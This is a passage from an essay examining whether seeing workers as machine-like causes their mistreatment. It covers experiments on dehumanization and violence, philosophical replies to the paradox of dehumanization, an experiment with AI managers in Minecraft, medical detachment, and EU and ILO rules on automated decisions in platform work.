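The claim that dehumanization affects only instrumental violence is less secure than it appears from the table. It requires evidence that the description's effect differs between the two motives, and finding that one effect is statistically significant and the other isn't doesn't establish that. Rai and colleagues' test of the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.086). If the description had the same effect under both motives, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in twelve.

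Another team has since repeated part of this work. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) had 162 social scientists bet on which of 41 published experiments would replicate, then repeated 26 of them. Rai and colleagues' study was among the twelve that the bettors thought most likely to replicate. The new sample had 855 people, compared with 182 in the original. These sizes are consistent with a repeat of the comparison between "a man" and John among people offered money. FORRT, an organization that catalogues replications, lists the replication as successful.

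With 855 people, a difference of only about 0.13 standard deviations would have counted as a successful replication, so the effect seems to be real but could be much smaller than the original. Across all 26 experiments, 14 replicated, and the new effects averaged 45% of the size of the original ones. If the replication included only the people offered money, it also doesn't add support for the claim about moral violence.

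### Whether punishment involves dehumanization too

In a 2018 reply to Rai and colleagues, Katrina Fincher, Nour Kteily and Emile Bruneau accepted that seeing victims as having less of a mind makes people apathetic toward them, and so more willing to harm them for gain. But they thought it was too narrow to define dehumanization as a failure to notice other people's minds. Someone can think of an enemy as clever and capable of pain but still less than human, because he seems depraved, dangerous and unable to change. Seeing an enemy that way could make violence feel necessary and even righteous.

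Fincher's earlier work suggests something similar. In *Perceptual dehumanization of faces is activated by norm violations*, Fincher and Tetlock (2016) found that people rely less on their usual way of processing faces when they look at someone who has broken a social norm, and that this makes punishing that person easier. If this counts as dehumanization, it does contribute to harm that people think is deserved.

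In *Reply to Fincher et al*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2018) answered that their critics hadn't disputed the findings, and that the narrow definition was deliberate. A broad definition makes it hard to tell whether people harm someone because they fail to see a mind or because they hate what they see. The two sides agree about the kind of case that matters most for the output view, and disagree mainly about whether the same word should also cover hatred.

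Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, tried to separate the effects of dehumanization from those of dislike. They pooled existing studies totaling 128,022 participants, surveyed 3,773 people about four violent conflicts, and ran an experiment with 753 Americans. Dehumanization predicted support for violence even after they accounted for dislike, and the experiment indicated that dehumanization can increase that support.

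That evidence is strong for war and political hatred, but it applies only loosely to work. Landry and colleagues studied people who openly deny that a group is fully human. In the best-known measure, participants rate how "evolved" a group is using a row of figures that runs from an ape-like ancestor to an upright human. Most of the research concerns people who see others as animals, and the harm it examines is severe injury or death. The warehouse manager would probably place both the packers and himself at the human end of the row, and still raise the pace.

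Brennan (2024), in *Attribution of undesirable character traits*, found that seeing criminals as having bad traits predicted how harshly people wanted to punish them, while denying them human traits did not. This result fits what Rai and colleagues would expect of punishment and is harder to reconcile with Fincher's view.

The dispute does bear on warnings, which managers can use to punish workers as well as to get more boxes packed. A manager who thinks packer 214 is lazy is blaming her, which requires seeing her as someone who could have tried harder. On Rai and colleagues' theory, seeing her as machine-like would not make him keener to punish laziness, but it would make it easier for him to ignore her wrist. Either attitude could lead to the same warning, and the packer would have no way to tell which one had.

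### An early experiment with electric shocks

Saying you would break someone's thumb is very different from doing it. *Disinhibition of Aggression Through Diffusion of Responsibility and Dehumanization of Victims* (Albert Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson, 1975) reports an experiment in which people believed they really were hurting others.

Students supervised a team that was supposedly making decisions in another room. When the team made a poor decision, the supervisors gave its members an electric shock, choosing one of ten strengths, though nobody actually received any shocks. Before starting, some students overheard that the team's members were perceptive and understanding, others overheard that they were an "animalistic, rotten bunch", and a third group heard nothing good or bad about them.

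Students shocked the "rotten" team more than twice as strongly as the "perceptive" team, and considerably more strongly than the team they had heard nothing about. Bandura and his co-workers also led some students to believe that the strength of each shock would be an average of several supervisors' choices. Sharing responsibility made students harsher, but the label made a bigger difference. Students who had heard good things about the team gave mild shocks whether or not they shared responsibility, and whether or not the shocks seemed to improve the team's decisions.

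This experiment is better evidence about conduct than a questionnaire, because the students thought the pain was real. But it's weaker evidence about the output view. "Animalistic" is the wrong form of dehumanization, since Stanley and Kay found that seeing a worker as animal-like did not make exploitation more acceptable. "Rotten" is an insult, and the students may have thought that a rotten bunch deserved stronger shocks, in which case the experiment was partly about punishment.

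The kind words are more relevant to the warehouse, because the manager hears nothing about the packers. Students who heard that the team was perceptive were gentler than those who heard nothing, and people who knew about John were less willing to hurt him for money. Both experiments suggest that the manager might treat the packers better if he heard something about them, even though he doesn't have a low opinion of them now.

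Webber (2014), in his doctoral thesis, thought that earlier research left room for doubt about whether dehumanization causes harmful behaviour. His own experiments measured how readily people killed insects after he had made the insects seem more or less human. Researchers can't ethically let volunteers injure one another, which is partly why so much of the evidence consists of opinions. Exploitation is easier to study ethically than violence because volunteers can decide how to divide real money or tedious work. Kim and McGill did something like this on a small scale in their experiments with gift cards and donated bonuses.

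### When exploitation changes how a worker looks

Stanley and Kay reversed the order in their last three studies and both supplementary ones. Participants first learned whether an employer was exploiting a worker, then judged what the worker was like. They were more likely to attribute machine-like qualities to exploited workers.

Nussbaum similarly predicted that using a slave as a mere tool tends to stop the owner from imagining how the slave feels. But Stanley and Kay's participants weren't using anyone. They may have reasoned that a person who puts up with unpaid Sundays can't mind them very much. This would often be a mistake, since she may have rent to pay and no other offer, and a worker's behaviour shows less about what she can comfortably bear when she has less choice.

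People who stand to gain from harming someone may have an additional motive to see that person as having less of a mind. In another experiment, Rai and colleagues asked some participants to imagine pricking a stranger's finger with a pin for $10. These participants rated the stranger's mental capacities at 3.91 on a five-point scale, about 0.7 standard deviations below the 4.46 given by those who hadn't imagined harming him. Imagining the same injury as a punishment for cruelty did not lower the ratings. Participants may have found it easier to imagine hurting the stranger for money if he seemed to feel less.

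Stanley and Kay warn that the two effects could create a "vicious cycle of suffering and unfair treatment". People tolerate the exploitation of a worker who seems machine-like, the exploitation makes her seem more machine-like, and they then tolerate more of it. PsyPost's *Managers tend to target loyal workers for exploitation, study finds* reports a similar warning from the research on loyal workers.

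Whether such a cycle gets out of hand depends on how strong the effects are. The following numbers are an illustration, not estimates from any study. Suppose that a packer comes to seem more machine-like by 1 unit, and that each unit increases exploitation by 0.4 units. Suppose also that each unit of exploitation makes her seem more machine-like by 0.5 units. The original change then leads to 0.4 units more exploitation, which makes her seem more machine-like by another 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 units. The next round adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the one after that adds 0.008. If all these changes last, the total is

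1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

So the cycle makes the original change a quarter larger and then fades out. In general, if the two strengths are *a* and *b*, the total change is 1/(1 − *ab*) times the original, as long as *ab* is less than 1.

| Effect of the view on exploitation | Effect of exploitation on the view | Product | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
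| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 5.26 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | Grows without limit |

Two effects can strengthen each other without producing a spiral. A spiral occurs only if the product of their sizes reaches 1, and effects that strong are rare in psychology.

The cycle also has a gap, because Stanley and Kay showed that people object less to the exploitation of machine-like workers, but not that employers then exploit them more. If only a quarter of the change in attitudes carried over into employers' behavior, the product in the illustration would fall from 0.2 to 0.05, and the total change would be about 1.05. The people who object may also not be the people who set the shifts. If customers stop minding how a warehouse treats its packers, that affects the packers only if the warehouse had been worried about the customers' objections.

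The effects may also weaken as a person seems less human. When Rai and colleagues repeated the pinprick experiment with a stranger who was asleep, participants already saw him as having less of a mind. Imagining hurting him for money didn't lower their ratings further, though the ratings were close to 3 on the five-point scale and had room to fall. Rai and colleagues suggest that once a victim seems sufficiently less than human, people have no need to dehumanize him further.

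A cycle that levels off can still do lasting damage. If packer 214 gets the worst shifts because she seems tough, and working them reinforces that impression, her reputation may outlast whatever started the cycle.

### From imaginary workers to real ones

Participants in Stanley and Kay's experiments gained nothing from the exploitation they judged and were free to condemn it. The experiments therefore don't show whether seeing workers as machine-like would still influence a manager who has a bonus to earn and sick-leave rules to follow.

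Experiment participants who judge a worker from a written description also can't hear from her. On a shop floor, the quiet packer might mention that her back hurts, and the manager might revise his opinion. Short descriptions are therefore a poor model of workplaces where people talk to each other, but a better model of the warehouse, where the manager knows even less about packer 214 than most participants know about an imaginary worker.

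Researchers studying real organizations have mostly asked workers how their employers make them feel. *Working like a machine or a beast* (2023) reports three surveys of employees. Those who felt that their organization treated them like machines or like animals were less satisfied with their jobs. Only feeling like a machine was associated with wanting to leave, and only feeling like an animal was associated with doing the job worse. These results support the distinction between the two forms, but each survey was done at a single time, so the surveys can't separate causes from effects. They also didn't measure what managers thought of their staff or demanded from them.

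Shift rotas could provide better evidence. Researchers could ask supervisors how warm and how tough each new packer seemed, then see who got the unpaid or exhausting shifts over the following months. They would need to compare packers with the same supervisor, speed and experience. To test whether bad shifts also change how supervisors see packers, they could study warehouses that assign the worst shifts by lottery. If packers who drew more of those shifts later seemed tougher and colder to their supervisors than those who drew fewer, the shifts would probably be the reason.

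## Mistreatment without a distorted view, and mechanical views without mistreatment

Examples of managers who see their staff as machines but treat them well can show that the output view isn't enough to produce mistreatment, and those who see their staff clearly but treat them badly can show that mistreatment doesn't require it. Such exceptions can't show that the view is harmless. Smoking causes lung cancer, even though some lifelong smokers never get it and some people who have never smoked do.

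Such examples also affect how much good changing people's views would do. Suppose that 50 of 200 managers have a distorted view of their staff, and that this doubles their risk of mistreating them from 10% to 20%. Ten of those 50 managers then mistreat their staff, along with 15 of the other 150. Correcting every distorted view would reduce the total from 25 to 20, so most of the mistreatment would continue even though distorted views were a real cause of some of it.

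### Cruelty that depends on seeing a person

In many cases blamed on dehumanization, the perpetrators seem to know that their victims are human. Smith calls this the paradox of dehumanization. Nazi propaganda likened Jews to rats, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nazi ideologues also regarded Jews as intelligent and highly competent, and the Nazis subjected them to humiliating punishments, which would make no sense if they saw them only as rats. Defenders of lynching in the United States often claimed that it brought the guilty to justice, and only a human being can be guilty of a crime.

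The philosopher Kate Manne argues that misogynists see women as threatening "in ways only a human being can be", and that only a human being can be someone's enemy, rival, traitor or subordinate. Strawson's account of resentment supports her view, since people resent only those they hold responsible.

The psychologist Paul Bloom accepts that people sometimes think of each other as less than human, but he thinks this is rarer than most researchers suppose. He complains that they have stretched the word "dehumanization" to cover almost any case of thinking badly of someone. Harriet Over, another psychologist, argues that people who call others vermin usually mean it as a metaphor for disgusting and dangerous human beings.

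Most of these examples involve hatred or a desire for revenge, which the warehouse manager doesn't feel. But Manne's list includes subordinates, and packer 214 is the manager's subordinate.

### What slaveholders knew

Slavery is a closer comparison than genocide, because slaveholders wanted people's labour. The historian Winthrop Jordan argued in 1968 that although American colonists called the people they enslaved subhuman, their everyday dealings with these people show that they really regarded them as fully human. The colonists frequently talked with them and often raped them.

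Other evidence suggests that slaveholders did have a distorted view of slaves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nineteenth-century defenders of slavery often claimed that slaves were relatively insensitive to pain and had underdeveloped moral emotions. White Americans also tended to compare slaves either to children who needed guidance or to beasts who needed taming. Because these claims were convenient to make in public, they are weaker evidence of what slaveholders believed than their behavior at home is.

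However, Jordan's evidence shows more about agency than about experience. An owner who talked to a woman every day must have known that she could think, remember and answer. He could still have given her pain no weight. The conversations count against the idea that he saw her as a plough or a cow, but they are compatible with something close to the output view.

Evidence that owners knew what enslaved people felt and used it against them would be better evidence against the output view. An owner who controlled a mother by threatening to sell her child must have believed that she loved the child, or the threat would have seemed pointless to him. Johannes Lang similarly argues that guards in Nazi concentration camps had to recognise that prisoners had inner lives, because one of the guards' main aims was to exert power over prisoners by making those inner lives subordinate to their own.

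Many ordinary exploiters also need an accurate picture of the people they exploit. A swindler has to know what his victim hopes for, and a blackmailer has to know what his victim is ashamed of. In the earlier wage example, an employer who can tell how frightened a worker is of missing the rent can better estimate the lowest wage she will accept. If packer 214's manager learned more about her, he might grant her sick leave, or he might realise how much unpaid work he could get out of her.

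This is a problem for the proposal that managers should simply get to know their staff. The participants who read about John were less willing to break his thumb for money, but nothing they learned about him would have helped them hurt him.

### Holding two views of the same person

Smith answers the paradox by arguing that dehumanizers see their victims as both human and subhuman, which makes the victims seem uncanny. If the victims also seem threatening, dehumanizers see them as monsters, which Smith calls demonizing dehumanization. If the victims don't seem threatening, he calls it enfeebling dehumanization. He thinks slaveholders held such contradictory beliefs. He also suggests that Heinrich Himmler devised the gas chambers partly to reduce face-to-face encounters in which guards might see their victims as human.

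People do contradict themselves, so this is possible. But the theory is hard to test, because a slaveholder's conversations count as signs of one belief and his cruelty as a sign of the other. Smith needs independent evidence of the contradiction, such as the feeling of uncanniness. The warehouse manager is unlikely to feel this about a column of packing rates.

Ben Phillips avoids the contradiction by arguing that people have two concepts of the human, a biological one and one of the "true" human, who is deeply committed to good moral values. In his studies, people tended to agree that serial killers are biologically human but not truly human. A Nazi could therefore have thought that Jews were biologically human but too evil to be truly human. This explains the mistreatment of enemies well, but it explains little about exploitation at work. An employer who underpays a patient, honest packer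 doesn't need to think she is evil, and may even think she is a better person than he is.

Nour Kteily and Alexander Landry propose that people compare others with an ideal human being. How far someone falls short depends on which traits they seem to lack and how much each trait matters to the observer. An observer who cares more about morality than intelligence will see a clever, wicked person as less human than a kind, stupid one, while still recognising something human in both.

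Of the three replies, this one fits the packers best, since the manager can credit them with memory and self-control and still overlook their fear and boredom. But hardly anyone matches an ideal, so on this view observers would dehumanize nearly everybody a little, and Bloom could again object that the word covers too much.

Pluralists such as Kronfeldner think the paradox is a "mirage". If harmful treatment is one form of dehumanization, a person can dehumanize someone while recognising that she is human. Nussbaum had already described a man who turns a woman into a thing although he knows, "in one dim corner" of his mind, that she is human. The pluralist view removes the puzzle about the word "dehumanization", but it doesn't explain why the mistreatment happens.

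### Whether the questionnaires measure dislike

Florence Enock, Harriet Over and their colleagues (2021) raised the more practical problem that standard measures of dehumanization may really measure dislike. One such measure comes from the theory of infrahumanization, which holds that people see other groups as having an incomplete human essence. Researchers first ask some participants which emotions are uniquely human. People usually name nostalgia, guilt and jealousy, but not fear or pleasure, which they think animals share. Other participants then say which emotions members of various groups feel. If they attribute fewer uniquely human emotions to another group, researchers conclude that they see its members as less human.

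The conclusion depends on which emotions and traits are on the list. If the uniquely human traits are all pleasant, such as "polite", "thoughtful" and "refined", someone who dislikes a group will rate it low on all of them, whether or not he sees it as less human. To separate the two explanations, the list also needs unpleasant traits that are uniquely human, such as "devious". Someone who sees the group as less human should rate it low on deviousness too, while someone who merely dislikes it should rate it high.

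Enock and colleagues found that people rate other groups highly on unpleasant traits, even when those traits are uniquely human. In 2022, Enock and Over argued that attributing antisocial emotions to other groups is also a better explanation than infrahumanization for people's reluctance to help them.

The dispute continued in 2023, when Jeroen Vaes published a direct reply to Enock and colleagues. Other researchers have defended different measures, including the row of figures from ape to human. Asking people to place a group on that picture might teach them to see the group as apes. Izydorczak, Grzyb and Dolinski (2022) tested this and found no evidence of it, a mildly reassuring sign that a demeaning picture does not easily change people's beliefs.

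The criticism is strongest against studies that compare the participants' own group with a rival one. It is weaker against Stanley and Kay, who found evidence that dislike did not explain their results. But warmth and emotional openness are attractive traits, so any study that uses them to measure humanity has to rule out dislike separately. The difference matters in practice because a manager who overlooks the packers' feelings may only need to hear about them, whereas one who dislikes the packers may already know and not care.

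### A lower wage without a grievance

Some mistreatment may not depend on how anyone views the victim. A possible example is the 40% wage cut in *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, which took place in a workplace the researchers built in the video game Minecraft. They recruited players as workers and gave them ten minutes to make an iron pickaxe, which players can do in several ways. Each worker did this three times while the manager's character watched.

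Before starting, workers rated their own skill as beginner, intermediate or advanced. After each round, the manager rated them on the same scale, and they earned nothing for "beginner", 20 cents for "intermediate" and 50 cents for "advanced". Workers then said how fair the evaluation was, and before the next round they reported how motivated they felt.

The researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of four kinds of manager. Some had a human manager, another participant who had excelled in training. Others had a human manager who first received an AI system's recommendation. The rest had one of two AI managers. One applied human-designed rules about how fast a worker was progressing towards the pickaxe. The other had learned from online workers' ratings of videos of people playing.

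| Who gave the rating | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average pay per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human manager with AI advice | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| AI trained on video ratings | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |
| Workers rating themselves | 8% | 61% | 31% | 28 cents, if managers had agreed |

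The 40% wage cut is the difference in pay between workers under the rule-based AI and those under human managers, so it doesn't mean that any worker's pay fell by 40% during the experiment. The rule-based AI gave the lowest rating less often than human managers did, so fewer workers finished a round with nothing, but it saved money by almost never giving the highest rating.

To explain why workers felt no less fairly treated under the rule-based AI, the researchers compared each rating with the one the worker had given themselves. Workers with a human manager thought a rating was much less fair if it was lower than their own, but this made less difference with the rule-based AI. The researchers suggest that people take less offence at a low rating from an impersonal system because it doesn't seem to express disrespect. When a human manager gave the ratings with the AI's advice, workers' sense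 of fairness again depended heavily on how they had rated themselves.

There may also be a simpler reason. Most workers had called themselves intermediate, and the rule-based AI usually gave them the same rating. It differed from human managers mainly in giving fewer people a higher rating than they had given themselves. The workers couldn't talk to each other, so they had little chance to learn, and resent, that people with human managers earned more.

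The experiment also can't rule out a modest loss of morale. The estimated effect of the rule-based AI on fairness was zero, but the margin of error allowed for a drop of 0.33. That is nearly half the 0.72 increase in workers' sense of fairness from getting the rating they expected instead of a lower one. The AI trained on videos, which paid about 60% less than human managers, reduced both fairness and motivation. But its estimated effect on motivation was only −0.14, compared with −0.07 for the rule-based AI, and the margins of error overlapped considerably, so these results don't establish that workers would tolerate a 40% pay cut but not a 60% one.

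The workers averaged about 26 years old, and 70% were men. They worked for around 40 minutes and couldn't speak to their managers. Packers who had shared a canteen for ten years would probably compare pay slips.

The rule-based AI may not have underpaid anyone, because the experiment had no independent standard of skill. Human managers rated 46% of performances as advanced, while only 31% of workers rated themselves that way, so the human managers may have been generous. By the workers' own ratings, though, the AI paid them about 10 cents too little per round.

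If that was unfair, it is hard to say who objectified the workers. Assuming the AI had no attitudes, it didn't see anyone as a thing. Nussbaum's definition also covers treatment, and the AI treated workers who progressed at the same pace as interchangeable and took no account of their feelings. But timing runners with a stopwatch is much the same, and nobody thinks a race objectifies them.

In a real company, the more important person would be whoever chose the AI and kept the savings. She might like the workers and know them well. She might have installed the system to end favouritism, then left it in place once she noticed that the wage bill had fallen. None of the changes in thinking on the five-link path would need to happen, and workers' anger would restrain her less than usual.

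### Doctors and the body as a mechanism

In medicine, some mechanical views of people do no harm, and some do good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Haque and Waytz (2012) divided the causes of dehumanization in hospitals into functional causes, which are necessary for effective and efficient care, and nonfunctional causes, which are by-products of other practices and don't help treat patients.

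Their main functional cause is the habit of seeing a patient as a mechanical system with interacting parts, which they argue frees mental resources for solving clinical problems. A surgeon who repairs packer 214's wrist has to work out which tendon has torn and how much load the repair will bear. Imagining how frightened she is would not help him, and might distract him. He thinks of her as a mechanism for an hour or two, for her benefit and with her consent.

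Illness often leaves patients less able to act for themselves, and Haque and Waytz argue that staff then tend to see them as animal-like, lacking agency. This view is nonfunctional, in that it doesn't help staff diagnose or cure anything. It could also be dangerous, because a patient who can't speak clearly depends more than others on someone noticing that she is in pain.

Detachment helps with only some problems. The surgeon has to ask the patient when her wrist hurts and what the pain feels like, because her experience is part of the evidence. After the operation, he may need to explain that she can't go back to packing for three months, and he will probably do that badly if he still thinks of her only as a set of tendons.

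Haque and Waytz also argue that detachment reduces burnout, since feeling every patient's distress would be exhausting. Critics such as Kalina Christoff and Dora Capozza's team reply that dehumanizing patients is a dysfunctional way to cope with stress and damages the relationship between patients and those who care for them.

Both sides could be right, but about different periods. Detachment might get a nurse through a terrible night but, after several years, make her work feel meaningless. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because exhausted people tend to withdraw from others. The most widely used burnout questionnaire counts an impersonal attitude to patients as a symptom, so a study that compared detachment with the total score would partly be comparing detachment with itself.

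Following new nurses over several years would help show whether detachment protects them, especially if researchers measured exhaustion and detachment separately. But even if it does, hospitals would have to compare it with other remedies, such as shorter shifts, which might protect nurses just as well without making them care less about patients.

Some patients may prefer impersonal care. Palmer and Schwan (2021) argue that replacing human caregivers with AI would probably lead to some beneficial dehumanization, though Sharkey and Sharkey take the opposite view. For example, a patient embarrassed about needing help in the bathroom might feel less exposed in front of a machine. Whether this benefits her overall depends partly on how much human company she has.

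The warehouse would benefit from some of the surgeon's detachment. An engineer might treat packers' wrists as hinges that wear out after a certain number of turns, and conclude that the shelves are too high. His description of the packers is as mechanical as the manager's, but it might have prevented packer 214's injury. He wants to know how the work affects her body, while the manager's screen shows only her output.

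### Treating labour as a commodity

Laws can require decent treatment whatever the employer's attitudes. The best-known principle of this kind began as a statement about attitudes. The signatories of the Treaty of Versailles (1919) agreed that labour should not be "regarded merely as a commodity or article of commerce", according to the Office of the Historian's *Section II.—General principles (Art. 427)*, an American government edition of the treaty. As in Kant's formula, the word "merely" allows people to sell their labour.

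The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a body in which governments, employers and workers agree on labour standards. In 1944 it adopted a declaration in Philadelphia that put the principle more bluntly: "labour is not a commodity". This makes more sense as a guide to policy than as a description, which seems false because people buy and sell labour every day. The declaration also calls for collective bargaining, protection of workers' life and health in all occupations, and a minimum living wage for every employed person who needs one.

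An employer can comply with all of this and still think of his workers as machines. In the wage example, a worker whose employer could replace her at no cost earned 60 a day. A legal minimum of 70 would raise her wage by 10 without changing his opinion of her, and he would still make 30 a day from her work. Collective bargaining would also help, because he can't use one packer as a cheap substitute for another if they negotiate together.

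### Limits on automated decisions

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), takes a similar approach to software. It covers digital labour platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, that use automated systems to organise people's work. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone, the law presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Employee status affects a worker's right to sick pay and a minimum wage.

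Some of its rules apply to everyone who works through a platform, including people who really are self-employed:

- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm.
- Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and request a review. The platform must reply within two weeks.
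- Platforms must evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with the involvement of workers' representatives.
- Automated systems may not process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, or predict whether workers will exercise rights such as collective bargaining.

A platform that could detect desperation might offer the most desperate drivers the lowest fares. The ban on emotional data can therefore protect workers, even though it may look like an order to ignore their feelings, which is what Nussbaum complained about. Workers still need some way to tell a person that they are ill, and the directive requires platforms to provide a contact person with whom they can discuss a decision.

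A case decided in Bologna, Italy, in 2020, described in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), shows what can happen without such a conversation. Deliveroo's system reduced couriers' access to shifts if they missed work, even when they were sick or on strike, and the court found this unlawful. The couriers' complaint would have been equally valid if everybody at Deliveroo had admired them.

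A rule that a human must decide can fail if the human approves whatever the software suggests. The directive tries to prevent this by requiring that the people who oversee automated decisions have the training and authority to override them, and by protecting them from dismissal for doing so. That seems wise, since having a human warehouse manager involved did not help packer 214.

The Minecraft experiment suggests another gap in the directive, which doesn't require a human to set pay unless the harm is equivalent to losing an account. A worker could ask for an explanation and a review of her pay, but people who don't feel unfairly treated have little reason to ask. The regular evaluations might catch a wage cut that nobody had complained about if the evaluators compared the software's pay with what human managers would have paid.

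On June 12, 2026, the ILO adopted a newer treaty, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for gig work. Countries that ratify it must require platforms to explain significant harmful decisions when workers ask, and to review suspensions and dismissals with "appropriate human involvement". This is weaker than requiring a human to make the original decision. The treaty comes into force a year after two countries have ratified it, so it can't bind anyone before June 2027.

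Both sets of rules cover platforms, so they would probably not help packer 214 unless the staffing firm hired her out through an app. The European Union's general data protection law applies more widely, but its provision on automated decisions focuses on those based solely on automated processing, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights*. A warehouse might therefore avoid that provision by having the manager look at each warning before sending it.

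### How many countries met the deadline

Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports that all but four of the 27 missed the deadline. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three, the same countries except Lithuania.

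Progress varied widely among the other 23 countries. Haász reports that about ten had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that gave platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft law. Stawiska adds that unions fear some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws, although under its own terms, the directive isn't a valid reason for reducing workers' protection.

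On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Countries that delay may eventually be fined. Simet and Bacciarelli note that the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for adopting a directive on whistle-blowers late.

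Older laws still give platform workers some protection. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems. But an EU directive generally gives people no rights against a private company until their own country has passed a law to implement it. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and most of them live in countries that haven't finished implementing the directive.
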